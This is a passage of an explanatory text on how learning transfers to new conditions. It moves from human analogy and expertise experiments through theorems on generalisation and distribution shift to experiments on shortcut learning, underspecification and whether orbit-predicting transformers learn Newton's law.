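Noticing a resemblance doesn't guarantee a solution. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, some students read about a general who divides his army exactly as the attacking general does, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see. With a hint to use their story, 49% of these students found at least part of the tumour solution, compared with 76% of those who had read about the attack and 8% of those who had read no story.

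Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish matching the parts of two problems from adapting the old method to the new problem. As Kilov describes their study, students learned to solve a problem about garden plants using a least common multiple, then tried problems about a marching band and packets of cookies. Even when the experimenters told them exactly which numbers corresponded, only 50–68% succeeded.

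An analogy can also mislead. Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a story in which the general tunnels under the mines. Eight of them then suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube through the stomach wall, although the problem rules out surgery. Five of the ten students without a story did the same. Even a useful analogy may keep people from thinking of other solutions. In the experiment with the parade, 28% of students with no story thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read about the attack.

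### What practice carries over

Schools around 1900 claimed that their exercises improved general powers such as attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). Six people estimated the areas of paper shapes. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after each guess, and estimated the original shapes again.

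After six people practised with rectangles, four of them did better than before on triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, and two did worse. One person's average error on these shapes fell from 28.0 to 5.2 square centimetres, while another's rose from 17.0 to 20.0. Relative to where they started, five of the six did better on rectangles like the ones they had practised with than on the other shapes.

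Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably carries over only when two tasks share "identical elements". The person who improved most had discovered a tendency to guess in one direction and learned to correct for it, which is as useful for circles as for rectangles.

In other experiments, people practised marking particular kinds of words on a page. One group practised finding words that contained both *e* and *s*. The group's accuracy improved most with *s* and *p*, and with *e* and *r*, pairs that each share a letter with the practised one. Another participant practised marking verbs for about 250 minutes. Afterwards, this person marked other parts of speech slightly faster, but their errors rose from 15 to 50. These individual results are weak evidence because the pages varied in difficulty, and Thorndike and Woodworth called the experiments rough.

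Their theory also leaves the word "element" vague. A shared letter is easy to identify in advance, but the general's problem and the doctor's share only the abstract idea of dividing a force and bringing it together at the target. If that counts as an identical element, the theory can explain almost any successful transfer afterwards. It makes a prediction only when someone specifies the elements before the test.

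### Experts when the patterns change

Experts can lose their advantage when familiar material from their subject is rearranged. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild them from memory. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

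Chase and Simon proposed that a chess master recognises familiar groups of pieces and remembers each group as a single item, called a *chunk*. If each chunk contains four or five pieces, someone who can hold only about five items in mind can remember 20 pieces or more. A board with randomly placed pieces has few familiar groups to recognise.

Textbooks have overstated the finding that chess masters recall random positions no better than weaker players. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, gathered 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, which had only three players. The advantage was small, though. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one.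 Gobet and Simon think that random boards contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and that masters recognise more of them.

These experiments tested memory, so they don't show that a master would play badly from an unusual position. Changing the rules of a game is a more direct test of flexibility. According to Kilov, who argues that human expertise is brittle, Sternberg and Frensch (1992) made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge and found that experts adapted less easily than novices. He gives no figures, so it's unclear whether the experts still played better than the novices. If an expert's success rate fell from 90% to 70%, for example, while a novice's fell from 40% to 38%, the expert would have lost more but would still be much better.

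Kilov also cites a study in which expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. In another, chess players solved four puzzles with the same pattern and then tried a fifth that had a better solution. Experts tended to reuse the familiar method, while less experienced players found the better one. In both cases, the experts' knowledge seems to have hindered them. Other expertise has no effect outside its subject. For example, radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.

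### How far is far?

Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* has nine dimensions, three for the content of what people transfer and six for the context. Gick and Holyoak's experiment with three stories, for example, can be classified along these dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | The fortress and the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | | |
| Learned skill | Is it a fixed procedure or a general principle? | A general principle |
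| Performance change | Should people become faster, more accurate or try a different approach? | Try a different approach |
| Memory demands | Must people remember and choose the idea themselves? | Yes, but the hint makes it easier |
| **Context** | | |
| Knowledge domain | Are the subjects similar? | No, one is military and the other medical |
| Physical context | Does the place change? | Little, if at all |
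| Temporal context | How much time passes? | A few minutes |
| Functional context | Does the purpose change? | From a memory test to problem-solving |
| Social context | Do people work alone or together? | Alone both times |
| Modality | Does the form of the material change? | No, both are written |

The story and the problem are about very different subjects, but the same experimenters present both on paper, close together in time and probably in place. This makes the poor result without a hint more striking. A student who learns an idea in a lecture and needs it at work ten years later has to transfer it across a much larger gap in time and place.

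The taxonomy also explains why there is no single figure for how often people manage far transfer. A test in a different subject after five minutes and a test in the same subject after five years may both count as "far", but an average of their results would describe neither well.

### When transfer succeeds

Detterman (1993) argues that people rarely transfer what they learn, though he admits that the progress of civilisation looks like a history of people applying old principles in new ways. He jokes that professors are people trying to make one significant transfer. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* contrasts his view with the claim that transfer is everywhere if researchers know where to look.

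In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most people missed the connection without a hint, but 7 of 17 solved the problem after memorising only the fortress story, and six of those seven said they had used it. Without a story, 10% or fewer found the solution. With a hint, most people could apply an idea from a single military story to medicine. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint helped significantly. So people can transfer ideas between distant subjects, but they often need help to notice the opportunity.

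Comparing examples may provide some of that help. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe earlier experiments in which people read two stories with the same kind of solution and wrote down what the stories had in common. The better their descriptions, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem, with or without a hint. The likely reason is that comparison separates the general idea from details such as the soldiers and roads. But people who write good descriptions may also be better at solving problems, so the correlation doesn't show that the descriptions caused the success.

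Barnett and Ceci concluded that substantial evidence supported transfer under some conditions, but that researchers hadn't tested many important conditions. Researchers also disagree about what counts as transfer. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational research from 2003 to 2009 that found that studies of transfer often didn't define it.

Most of these experiments also measure performance at one moment. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that practice on one task might help people learn a second one faster even if it didn't improve their initial performance, but their tests couldn't detect this. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so the experiments may underestimate the kind of transfer that matters most under his definition.

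### Using people as a standard for machines

If a language model can state a fact but doesn't use it when it would help, that failure alone doesn't show whether the model works like a person. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants did the same, but very different processes can produce the same mistake.

A fair comparison also has to give people and models the same help. A model that sees a worked example just before a similar question is closer to the students who got a hint. Comparing its score with that of people who had to think of the example themselves would favor the model, just as giving only the people a hint would favor the people.

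Gick and Holyoak's design is useful for testing AI models because it lets researchers check separately whether a model can reproduce an idea, whether it uses the idea unprompted, and whether it succeeds after a hint. But the original story and problem are no longer suitable, because psychologists have written about the tumour problem so often that a large language model has probably read the answer many times. Gick and Holyoak asked participants whether they already knew the solution, and in two experiments they discarded the data of someone who did.

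The chess experiments are harder to apply to AI systems because they depend on a limit of human memory. A computer can store the position of every piece on a random board without recognising any pattern, so its perfect score would not be evidence of how well it plays chess.

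## What theory proves about carrying learning to new conditions

A theorem can cover every change of conditions of a certain kind, while an experiment can show that a learner coped with one particular change. But the theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and many of those assumptions are about the world rather than the learner.

### Why no learner is best at everything

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which shows that if all possible sets of answers are equally likely, every learner does equally well on average on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose there are eight cases, each with the answer "yes" or "no", and a learner has seen the answers to six. The other two have four possible sets of answers: yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. If all four are equally likely, a learner that guesses "yes" both times gets two, one, one and none right,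 an average of one out of two. Any other guess has the same average. The six known answers don't help, because all four possibilities fit them equally well.

The general proof uses the same count with more cases. It assumes that every way of assigning answers is equally likely, so the training data carry no information about the other cases. It also leaves out performance on the training cases, where a learner could succeed by memory alone. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares leaving them out to studying only search methods that never look in the same place twice.

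The tie between learners holds when an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose instead that a learner may answer with any number from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", and the penalty is the squared distance from the right answer. A learner that always answers ½ then gets a penalty of ¼ per case, while one that commits to "yes" or "no" gets ½ on average. The first learner does better because it is cautious, but it still can't predict anything.

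Many rules fit the same training data equally well, and a learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to prefer some of them over others. A statistician who draws a straight line through ten points has one, and so does an image model designed to treat a cat in the corner like a cat in the middle. Training can supply a bias too. It adjusts numbers called weights, and developers often add a penalty for large ones. Zhao describes how this penalty can keep changing a model that already fits every training example, moving it from memorised answers towards a rule that the examples share. Zhao sketches this mechanism but does not prove a complete theorem about deep networks.

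Any success on unseen cases therefore depends on an inductive bias that suits the problem. How discouraging this is depends on what real problems are like. Of all the ways to label 1,000 cases "yes" or "no", fewer than one in 10²⁹ can be produced by a computer program of 900 bits or less. If all labellings were equally likely, there would almost certainly be no pattern worth learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks fit it well. It also cites a proof that preferring simple labellings is enough for learning when the data are simple. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence similarly gives simple environments more weight.

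This seems a good answer to the claim that the theorem makes general-purpose learning hopeless. It is less reassuring about distribution shift, because the simplest rule that fits the training data may be a shortcut. For example, in the start-up's blood samples from students and older patients, age was probably easier to detect than the disease.

Zhao's related argument doesn't need all labellings to be equally likely. Suppose a developer trains an X-ray model only on adults, and a tenth of the patients at a new hospital are children. Imagine two worlds where the right answers are the same for every adult but opposite for every child. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the same training produces the same model, and its error rates on children in the two worlds add up to 100%. In at least one world, it is wrong about at least half the children, or at least 5% of all patients.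 A developer with no data on children can rule out that world only by assuming that something true of adults is also true of children.

### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained in one setting should work in another. Their bound applies to yes-or-no questions and to a fixed class of rules, such as all the rules that one type of model can express. For any rule in the class,

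error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½ · d + λ

The distance d depends on how often rules in the class disagree. Two rules might give different answers on 10% of the old inputs and 30% of the new ones, a change of 20 percentage points. If no other pair's rate of disagreement changes more, ½ · d is 20%. A difference between the settings that doesn't change any pair's rate of disagreement doesn't affect d.

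The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two settings that any single rule can achieve. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases in each setting, λ is 2%. A trained rule with a 5% error rate in the old setting then has an error rate of at most 5% + 20% + 2% = 27% in the new one.

The proof compares the trained rule with the best joint rule. In the old setting, the trained rule is wrong on 5% of cases and the joint rule on 1%. They can disagree on at most 6%, because when two yes-or-no answers differ, one of them must be wrong. Moving to the new setting can raise their disagreement by at most 20 points, to 26%. The trained rule is wrong there only if it disagrees with the joint rule or the joint rule is also wrong. The second case adds at most one point, so the trained rule is wrong on at most 27% of cases.

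A developer can estimate the distance by collecting inputs from the new setting, without knowing any right answers. This doesn't work for λ, as the earlier example of swapping every "cat" and "dog" label shows. The pictures are the same with or without the swap, so the distance is zero in both cases. If one rule in the class is always right, λ is also zero without the swap. With the swap, a rule with an error of 5% on the old data has an error of 95% on the new data. Every rule's two error rates add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. The developer can't determine which λ applies from only the old data and the new pictures.

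Reducing the distance can also make λ worse. In *domain-adversarial training*, one part of a model learns to process inputs so that another part can't tell which setting they came from. This helps if the differences between settings are irrelevant to the task. But suppose the task is to decide whether a news story is about soccer, and the two settings are British and American newspapers. "Football" usually means soccer in British newspapers and a different game in American ones, so the model can use one rule for both only if it can still recognise the country. Zhao warns that the method is appropriate only if it can remove the signs of the setting without removing information about the answer.

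Labelled cases from the new setting avoid much of this guesswork. Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to combine a few of them with a large amount of old data. The best weighting of the errors on the old and new data depends on the distance between the settings, the number of cases from each and the complexity of the class of rules. With this weighting, they obtained a bound at least as tight as those for using only the new data or weighting both errors equally. For settings with no new labels, Zhao describes a recent approach called *testable learning*, which lets the learner reject a new setting if its inputs fail a test, instead of always producing a rule.

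### When an agent must have learned causes

Ben-David and colleagues' bound covers one new setting at a time. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it performs well in a great many settings. An agent's *regret* is the average payoff of the best possible decisions minus that of its own decisions. A *causal model* is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model predicts what will happen if someone changes a variable from outside.

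Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To put made-up numbers on it, suppose that half the patients on the old ward have an infection. Skin sores affect 90% of the infected patients and 10% of the others. These figures fit two graphs:

infection → sores

sores → infection

The infection may cause the sores, or the sores may let the infection in. On the new ward, a cream has prevented any sores from forming. Antibiotics are worth giving if the chance of infection is above 30%.

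| | Infection causes sores | Sores let infection in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection without sores, old ward | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of infection, new ward | 50% | 10% |
| Best decision on the new ward | Treat everyone | Treat no one |

The two graphs give identical frequencies on the old ward, so the doctor can't tell which is right from that ward's records, however many there are. A doctor who does well on the new ward by more than luck must have got the direction of the arrow from another source.

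Richens and Everitt generalised this by proving that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of shifts, an observer who knows the agent's payoffs can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. If the regret is zero, the model is exact.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that treating an infected patient gains 7 points and treating a healthy one loses 3, so treatment is worthwhile when the chance of infection is above 30%. The observer gives the agent a mixture of patients. A share q comes from the ward with the cream, where the chance of infection is an unknown p, and the rest come from a ward where nobody has sores or an infection. The chance of infection in the mixture is q · p, so the best decision changes when q · p = 0.3. If the agent starts treating patients at q = 0.6, then p = 0.3/0.6, or 50%.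 The observer then repeats the procedure with wards where everyone has sores. If p is again 50%, sores make no difference to infection, and the graph has no arrow from sores to infection. Similar comparisons give the other arrows and probabilities.

An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. An agent that can lose up to 0.3 points per patient might switch anywhere between q = 0.54 and q = 0.66, so the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from about 45% to 56%. For small regret, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables. It recovered the causal structure much more accurately than guessing, even from agents with fairly high regret.

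The theorem has a wide scope in some respects and a narrow one in others.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Fixing a variable, moving it by a set amount, adding noise, hiding an input, or a random mixture of such changes | New variables, biased selection of cases, a change of goal |
| Decisions | Those that don't affect the situation the payoff depends on, such as a diagnosis | Those that do affect it, such as steering a car |

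The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the setting, since otherwise an agent could do well everywhere without learning anything about the setting. It does not cover a few finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the situation, but they haven't proved it. They assume the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge.

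The theorem assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of these changes to every variable that affects its payoff, including variables it never observes. This would be very hard to establish for any real system. An agent that copes with fewer shifts should reveal only part of the causal model. Before this result, it was unclear whether causal knowledge was necessary, because deep learning has many other inductive biases that might be enough. The theorem shows that causal knowledge is necessary for the full range of shifts, but a diagnostic model that only has to handle five known types of scanner may still manage without it.

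Richens and Everitt point out that the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 proves much less than its reputation suggests, and that its conclusion can be trivial. People often cite it as proof that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system. Richens and Everitt's own theorem is more precise, but it concerns what an observer can work out from an agent's decisions. It leaves open what form the knowledge takes inside the agent, so it would also apply to a lookup table like Block's that held the right decision for every shift.

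They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any goal that depends on the same variables. Such a model can therefore serve as a *world model*, an internal representation of the states and rules that produce the data, which can be used for more than one task. Accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a world model. For example, a network can predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned the law of gravity.

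The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit both graphs, a learner needs more assumptions or data to choose between them. Unlabelled data from a new setting can sometimes help. For example, if a vaccine that acts only on the infection also makes sores rarer, the arrow must run from infection to sores.

### Changes that the text does not show

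*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies changes in variables that are unavailable to a language model. Some of these variables are outside the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. Others are in the text, where a human reader could find them, but are lost when the model turns the text into numbers.

For example, suppose 90% of the people who write "Well, that went brilliantly" on one website are being sarcastic, compared with 10% on another. A model given only this sentence has to label it the same way on both sites. With either label, its error rates on the sentence add up to 100% across the two sites. If the model's input also included each writer's intention, this would be an ordinary covariate shift. Without that information, the relation between text and answer appears to have changed, as in a concept shift.

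The usual way to estimate performance in a new setting is to reweight the old examples. If long reviews are twice as common there, each long review counts double. This corrects only for differences that the model can detect. *Omitted-variable bias* is the error that remains in the estimate because relevant variables are missing. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on its size:

omitted-variable bias ≤ S · σ · ν

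Here σ measures how badly the visible features predict the model's loss on each example. ν measures how unevenly the reweighting treats the old examples, and equals 1 if it leaves their weights unchanged. S is the strength of the omitted variables. It is larger if they would help predict the model's loss, if they would help tell the two settings apart, and if these two effects coincide. A developer can estimate σ and ν from data, but S depends on variables that nobody has recorded.

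As a made-up example, suppose the reweighted estimate of a model's loss is 0.20, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.1. With the same data, the estimate needs no correction if S is zero, but the loss in the new setting could be as high as 0.31 if S is 0.25.

Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible S by hiding some known features and measuring how much difference they make. This is sensible, but the unknown variables could still be stronger than the known ones.

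A test of the idea on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, used competition mathematics problems that the model had probably seen in training and altered versions that it probably hadn't. Reweighting overestimated the model's performance on the altered problems. The overestimate was larger when the alteration changed a problem's logic than when it changed only surface details such as the numbers.

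In other experiments, they trained models to do as well as possible in the worst case for an assumed S. One task was to predict how positive readers would find a sentence. The training sentences came from writers who meant to sound positive, and the test sentences from writers who didn't. Performance improved as the assumed S rose to about 0.8, then declined. For detecting hate speech on one social media site after training on another, the best value was about 0.06. An assumption that suits one task could therefore be far too pessimistic for another. The models were linear and used dictionary-based features of the text, so the results don't show how much a large language model would gain from this training.

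### How loose the bounds are

The 27% in the earlier example is an upper limit, and the real error could be 5% or lower. Often the limit is too high to be informative. Suppose every X-ray from the new hospital carries a small stamp, and the class of rules includes "yes if there is a stamp" and "always no". These two rules never disagree on the old X-rays and always disagree on the new ones, so ½ · d is 100%. Ben-David and colleagues' bound then doesn't rule out the model being wrong every time, even if the stamp has no effect on its answers. A large neural network can express so many rules that, for almost any difference between two collections of data, some pair of rules will probably disagree more often on one collection than on the other, whether or not the difference matters.

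Calculating the bound for a large language model would be even harder, because most people know little about its training data. Most of its tasks also aren't yes-or-no questions. The bound takes the error under the old conditions as given, but Zhao notes that classical generalisation bounds can be loose for models that fit their training data perfectly, even without any shift.

The theorems are more useful for showing what information a developer lacks. A developer with data from several hospitals can look for a rule that works in all of them. *Invariant risk minimisation* trains a model to represent its inputs so that the same final rule is best in every training setting. If a scanner's brand predicts disease in one hospital but not in another, this training should discourage the model from using the brand. If the brand predicts disease equally well in every hospital, the brand will look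 as reliable as a real symptom. Zhao reports that in comparisons of such methods, the data's coverage and how researchers choose the final model can matter as much as the method.

All these results also assume that the new setting stays fixed. But users adapt their prompts to a language model's answers, much as the lender's applicants started wearing Oxfords, so a distance measured before release can soon be out of date.

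## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

The theorems show what information training data can lack, but they can't be used to predict which features of the data a real network will rely on. Researchers can find out by building the training data themselves, changing one feature, retraining the model and seeing whether its behaviour outside the training context changes.

### Shortcuts

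Suppose a model is trained to tell cows from camels using equal numbers of pictures of each. The background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Shape identifies the animal in only 90%, because some animals are far away or partly hidden.

| Backgrounds | Accuracy using background | Accuracy using shape |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 90% |
| Random | 50% | 90% |
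| Swapped, so that 95% of animals stand on the wrong ground | 5% | 90% |

The model that uses the background would score higher on a held-out test. Using both cues wouldn't help. If they fail independently, the background is right and shape wrong in 9.5% of the training pictures (0.95 × 0.10), while shape is right and the background wrong in 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05). The best policy is therefore to follow the background whenever the two disagree, which again gives 95% accuracy. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't change this. But if more than a ninth of the training pictures had random backgrounds, the background would be right less than 90% of the time overall, and shape would become the better cue.

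Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many well-known failures of neural networks are cases of shortcut learning. As a simple demonstration, they trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes swapped corners, it classified them by location instead of shape.

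Both cues predicted the label perfectly in this experiment's training data, so the data gave no reason to prefer either, and the network's inductive bias determined which one it used. Location was probably easier to detect than an outline. Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact using the smell of the paint.

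### Equal scores, different models

The early days of an epidemic are a simple case of underspecification, in which several models fit the same data equally well. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − γ per day, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and γ is the share of patients who recover per day. In a made-up example, one model has β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, and another has β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. Both predict growth of about 22% a day, so we can't choose between them using early case counts. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second only 15%.

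In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) illustrate underspecification with an epidemic, then show that large neural networks have the same problem. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same pictures with the same procedure. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the network's starting weights. They scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on pixelated pictures varied far more. The same thing happened with models that examine photographs of the retina, when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

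A developer who trains a model only once gets one of these copies more or less at random. Training several and choosing the one with the best test score helps little, because the scores hardly differ. The developer needs a test on which the copies perform differently, and has to know in advance that conditions such as blurry pictures or a new camera will matter.

### A network that predicts orbits

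With cows, anyone can say which cue the model should have used. With planets, physicists can write it down exactly. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which predicts where a planet will be but not why. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and a great deal else:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies in terms of their masses and the distance between them.

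The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each, and each system was written out as a sequence of positions. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It was small by current standards, with 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was.

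Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and tested it on the rest. It predicted the forces poorly, even though the correct force always points straight at the sun.

In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, the network had to predict only the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues looked for the law that the network's predictions followed by using *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance from the sun. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered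 Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the training examples were sufficient for a learner with the right information.

A light planet follows the same path whatever its mass, so one could object that its positions can't reveal everything the force depends on. But in the test on our own planets, Vafa and colleagues removed the masses from the problem by scaling the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both does reveal the masses. That gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

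### Testing what a network learns easily

A network might fail to predict forces for a reason specific to forces, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It trains a network on a few examples of a new task and checks whether the network generalizes from them according to the true *state* of the world. For planets, the state is their masses, relative positions and velocities.

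The probe is easiest to follow in another of their experiments, in which a counter moves along a track of five squares. A network reads sequences of moves. Starting from the first square, "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second, so they lead to the same state. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 sequences with the labels of the squares they end on.
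3. Record the copy's labels for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network keeps track of the square, it should always give the same label to two sequences that end on the same square, and often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues score each property from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. The transformer always predicted a legal next move on the track, but it scored only 0.48 on the first property and 0.68 on the second.

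For orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues studied networks trained on records of the board game Othello and found a clue to what such networks learn instead. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the networks tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors that left the set of legal moves correct. These errors didn't matter for predicting the next move, which was all the training had required.

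A model can score poorly on the probe and still carry over something useful from its training. The transformer trained on Othello did no better on the probe than one that started from random weights. But when both learned to judge which colour had more pieces, the Othello-trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Among the five types of network trained on Othello, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, though five is a small sample for a correlation.

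### How the network reads positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on forces to choices in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem, including how they encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word in a vocabulary. The network represents each symbol by a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

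The network had learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a linear formula that would recover each bin's true coordinate from the network's numbers, and the best one reached an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without accurate coordinates, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

In small experiments with simple waves, they measured how the error in this map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

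1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions coarser.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors add up when a network forecasts from its own earlier predictions, and that bins limit this by allowing only a fixed set of positions. With continuous coordinates, the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a little random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect ones. Continuous coordinates then gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data they tried.

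### How far back it looks

The improved network still hadn't learned Newton's law. When it was given the previous 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network had learned something like Kepler's geometric description of orbits when its memory was long, and something like Newton's force-based description when it was short.

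Two positions are enough for a force calculation. If an object moves from 10 to 12 along a line and nothing acts on it, it will be at 14 after the next step. If it turns up at 13, something has pulled it back by 1. In general,

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · (time step)²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the object's mass. Many ellipses around the sun pass through any two points, so fitting a curve is a much less natural approach.

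This works partly because Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by making all their planets orbit a star of the same strength, so position alone determines the acceleration. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly the star pulls.

The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate forecasts, because a long record averages out noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore didn't favour learning forces. Kepler's ellipses are also a compact idea that holds for any light planet around a single star, though they fail when a heavy neighbour pulls the planet off course. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations far outside its training, but they didn't test this. Richens and Everitt's theorem about when causal knowledge is necessary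 doesn't imply that a network must learn Newton's law if it only has to forecast ordinary orbits.

The two studies also tested different things. Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be read from the network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses such information when it learns a new task, which it may not do even if it contains the information.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to a direct test. They kept the bins and the training on next positions but tried various additions. They then fine-tuned each network on 25 correct forces per orbit and measured whether its other predicted forces pointed the right way. A score of 1 means exactly the right direction, and 0 means at right angles to it. The plain network averaged 0.34. The best of nine versions averaged 0.54, equivalent to every predicted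 force being off by about 57 degrees. That version used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective that encouraged its internal representation of a planet to change consistently from one moment to the next. This is progress on the original test, but the result comes from a single training run, and the predicted forces are still far from Newton's.

Christou and colleagues also found that a model's forecasts can improve while its predictions follow physics less closely. In three training runs, the extra objective reduced the average squared error of forecasts by about a third. But the predicted orbits drifted more in *angular momentum*, a measure of how much an object is circling, which stays constant for a real planet alone with its star. In two further runs, the objective didn't improve the forecasts either.

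The nonsensical laws show that excellent predictions are weak evidence that a network has found the underlying law, even when the law is simple and the training data follow it exactly. They don't show that transformers can't represent forces. Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, but with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. Scientists already use predictive models to study compounds that nobody has made and proteins whose folding is unknown, where they have no known law to check the models against. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

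### From mathematics to other subjects

Many developers train language models heavily on mathematics, partly in the hope that practice in reasoning will carry over to other subjects. Schools around 1900 had much the same hope for their pupils. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested it on more than 20 publicly available models. They measured transfer as a ratio:

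average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics

If training raises a model's mathematics scores by 40% and its other scores by 10%, the ratio of other gains to mathematics gains is 0.25. A negative ratio means the model got better at mathematics and worse at other tasks. Most models that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other kinds of task.

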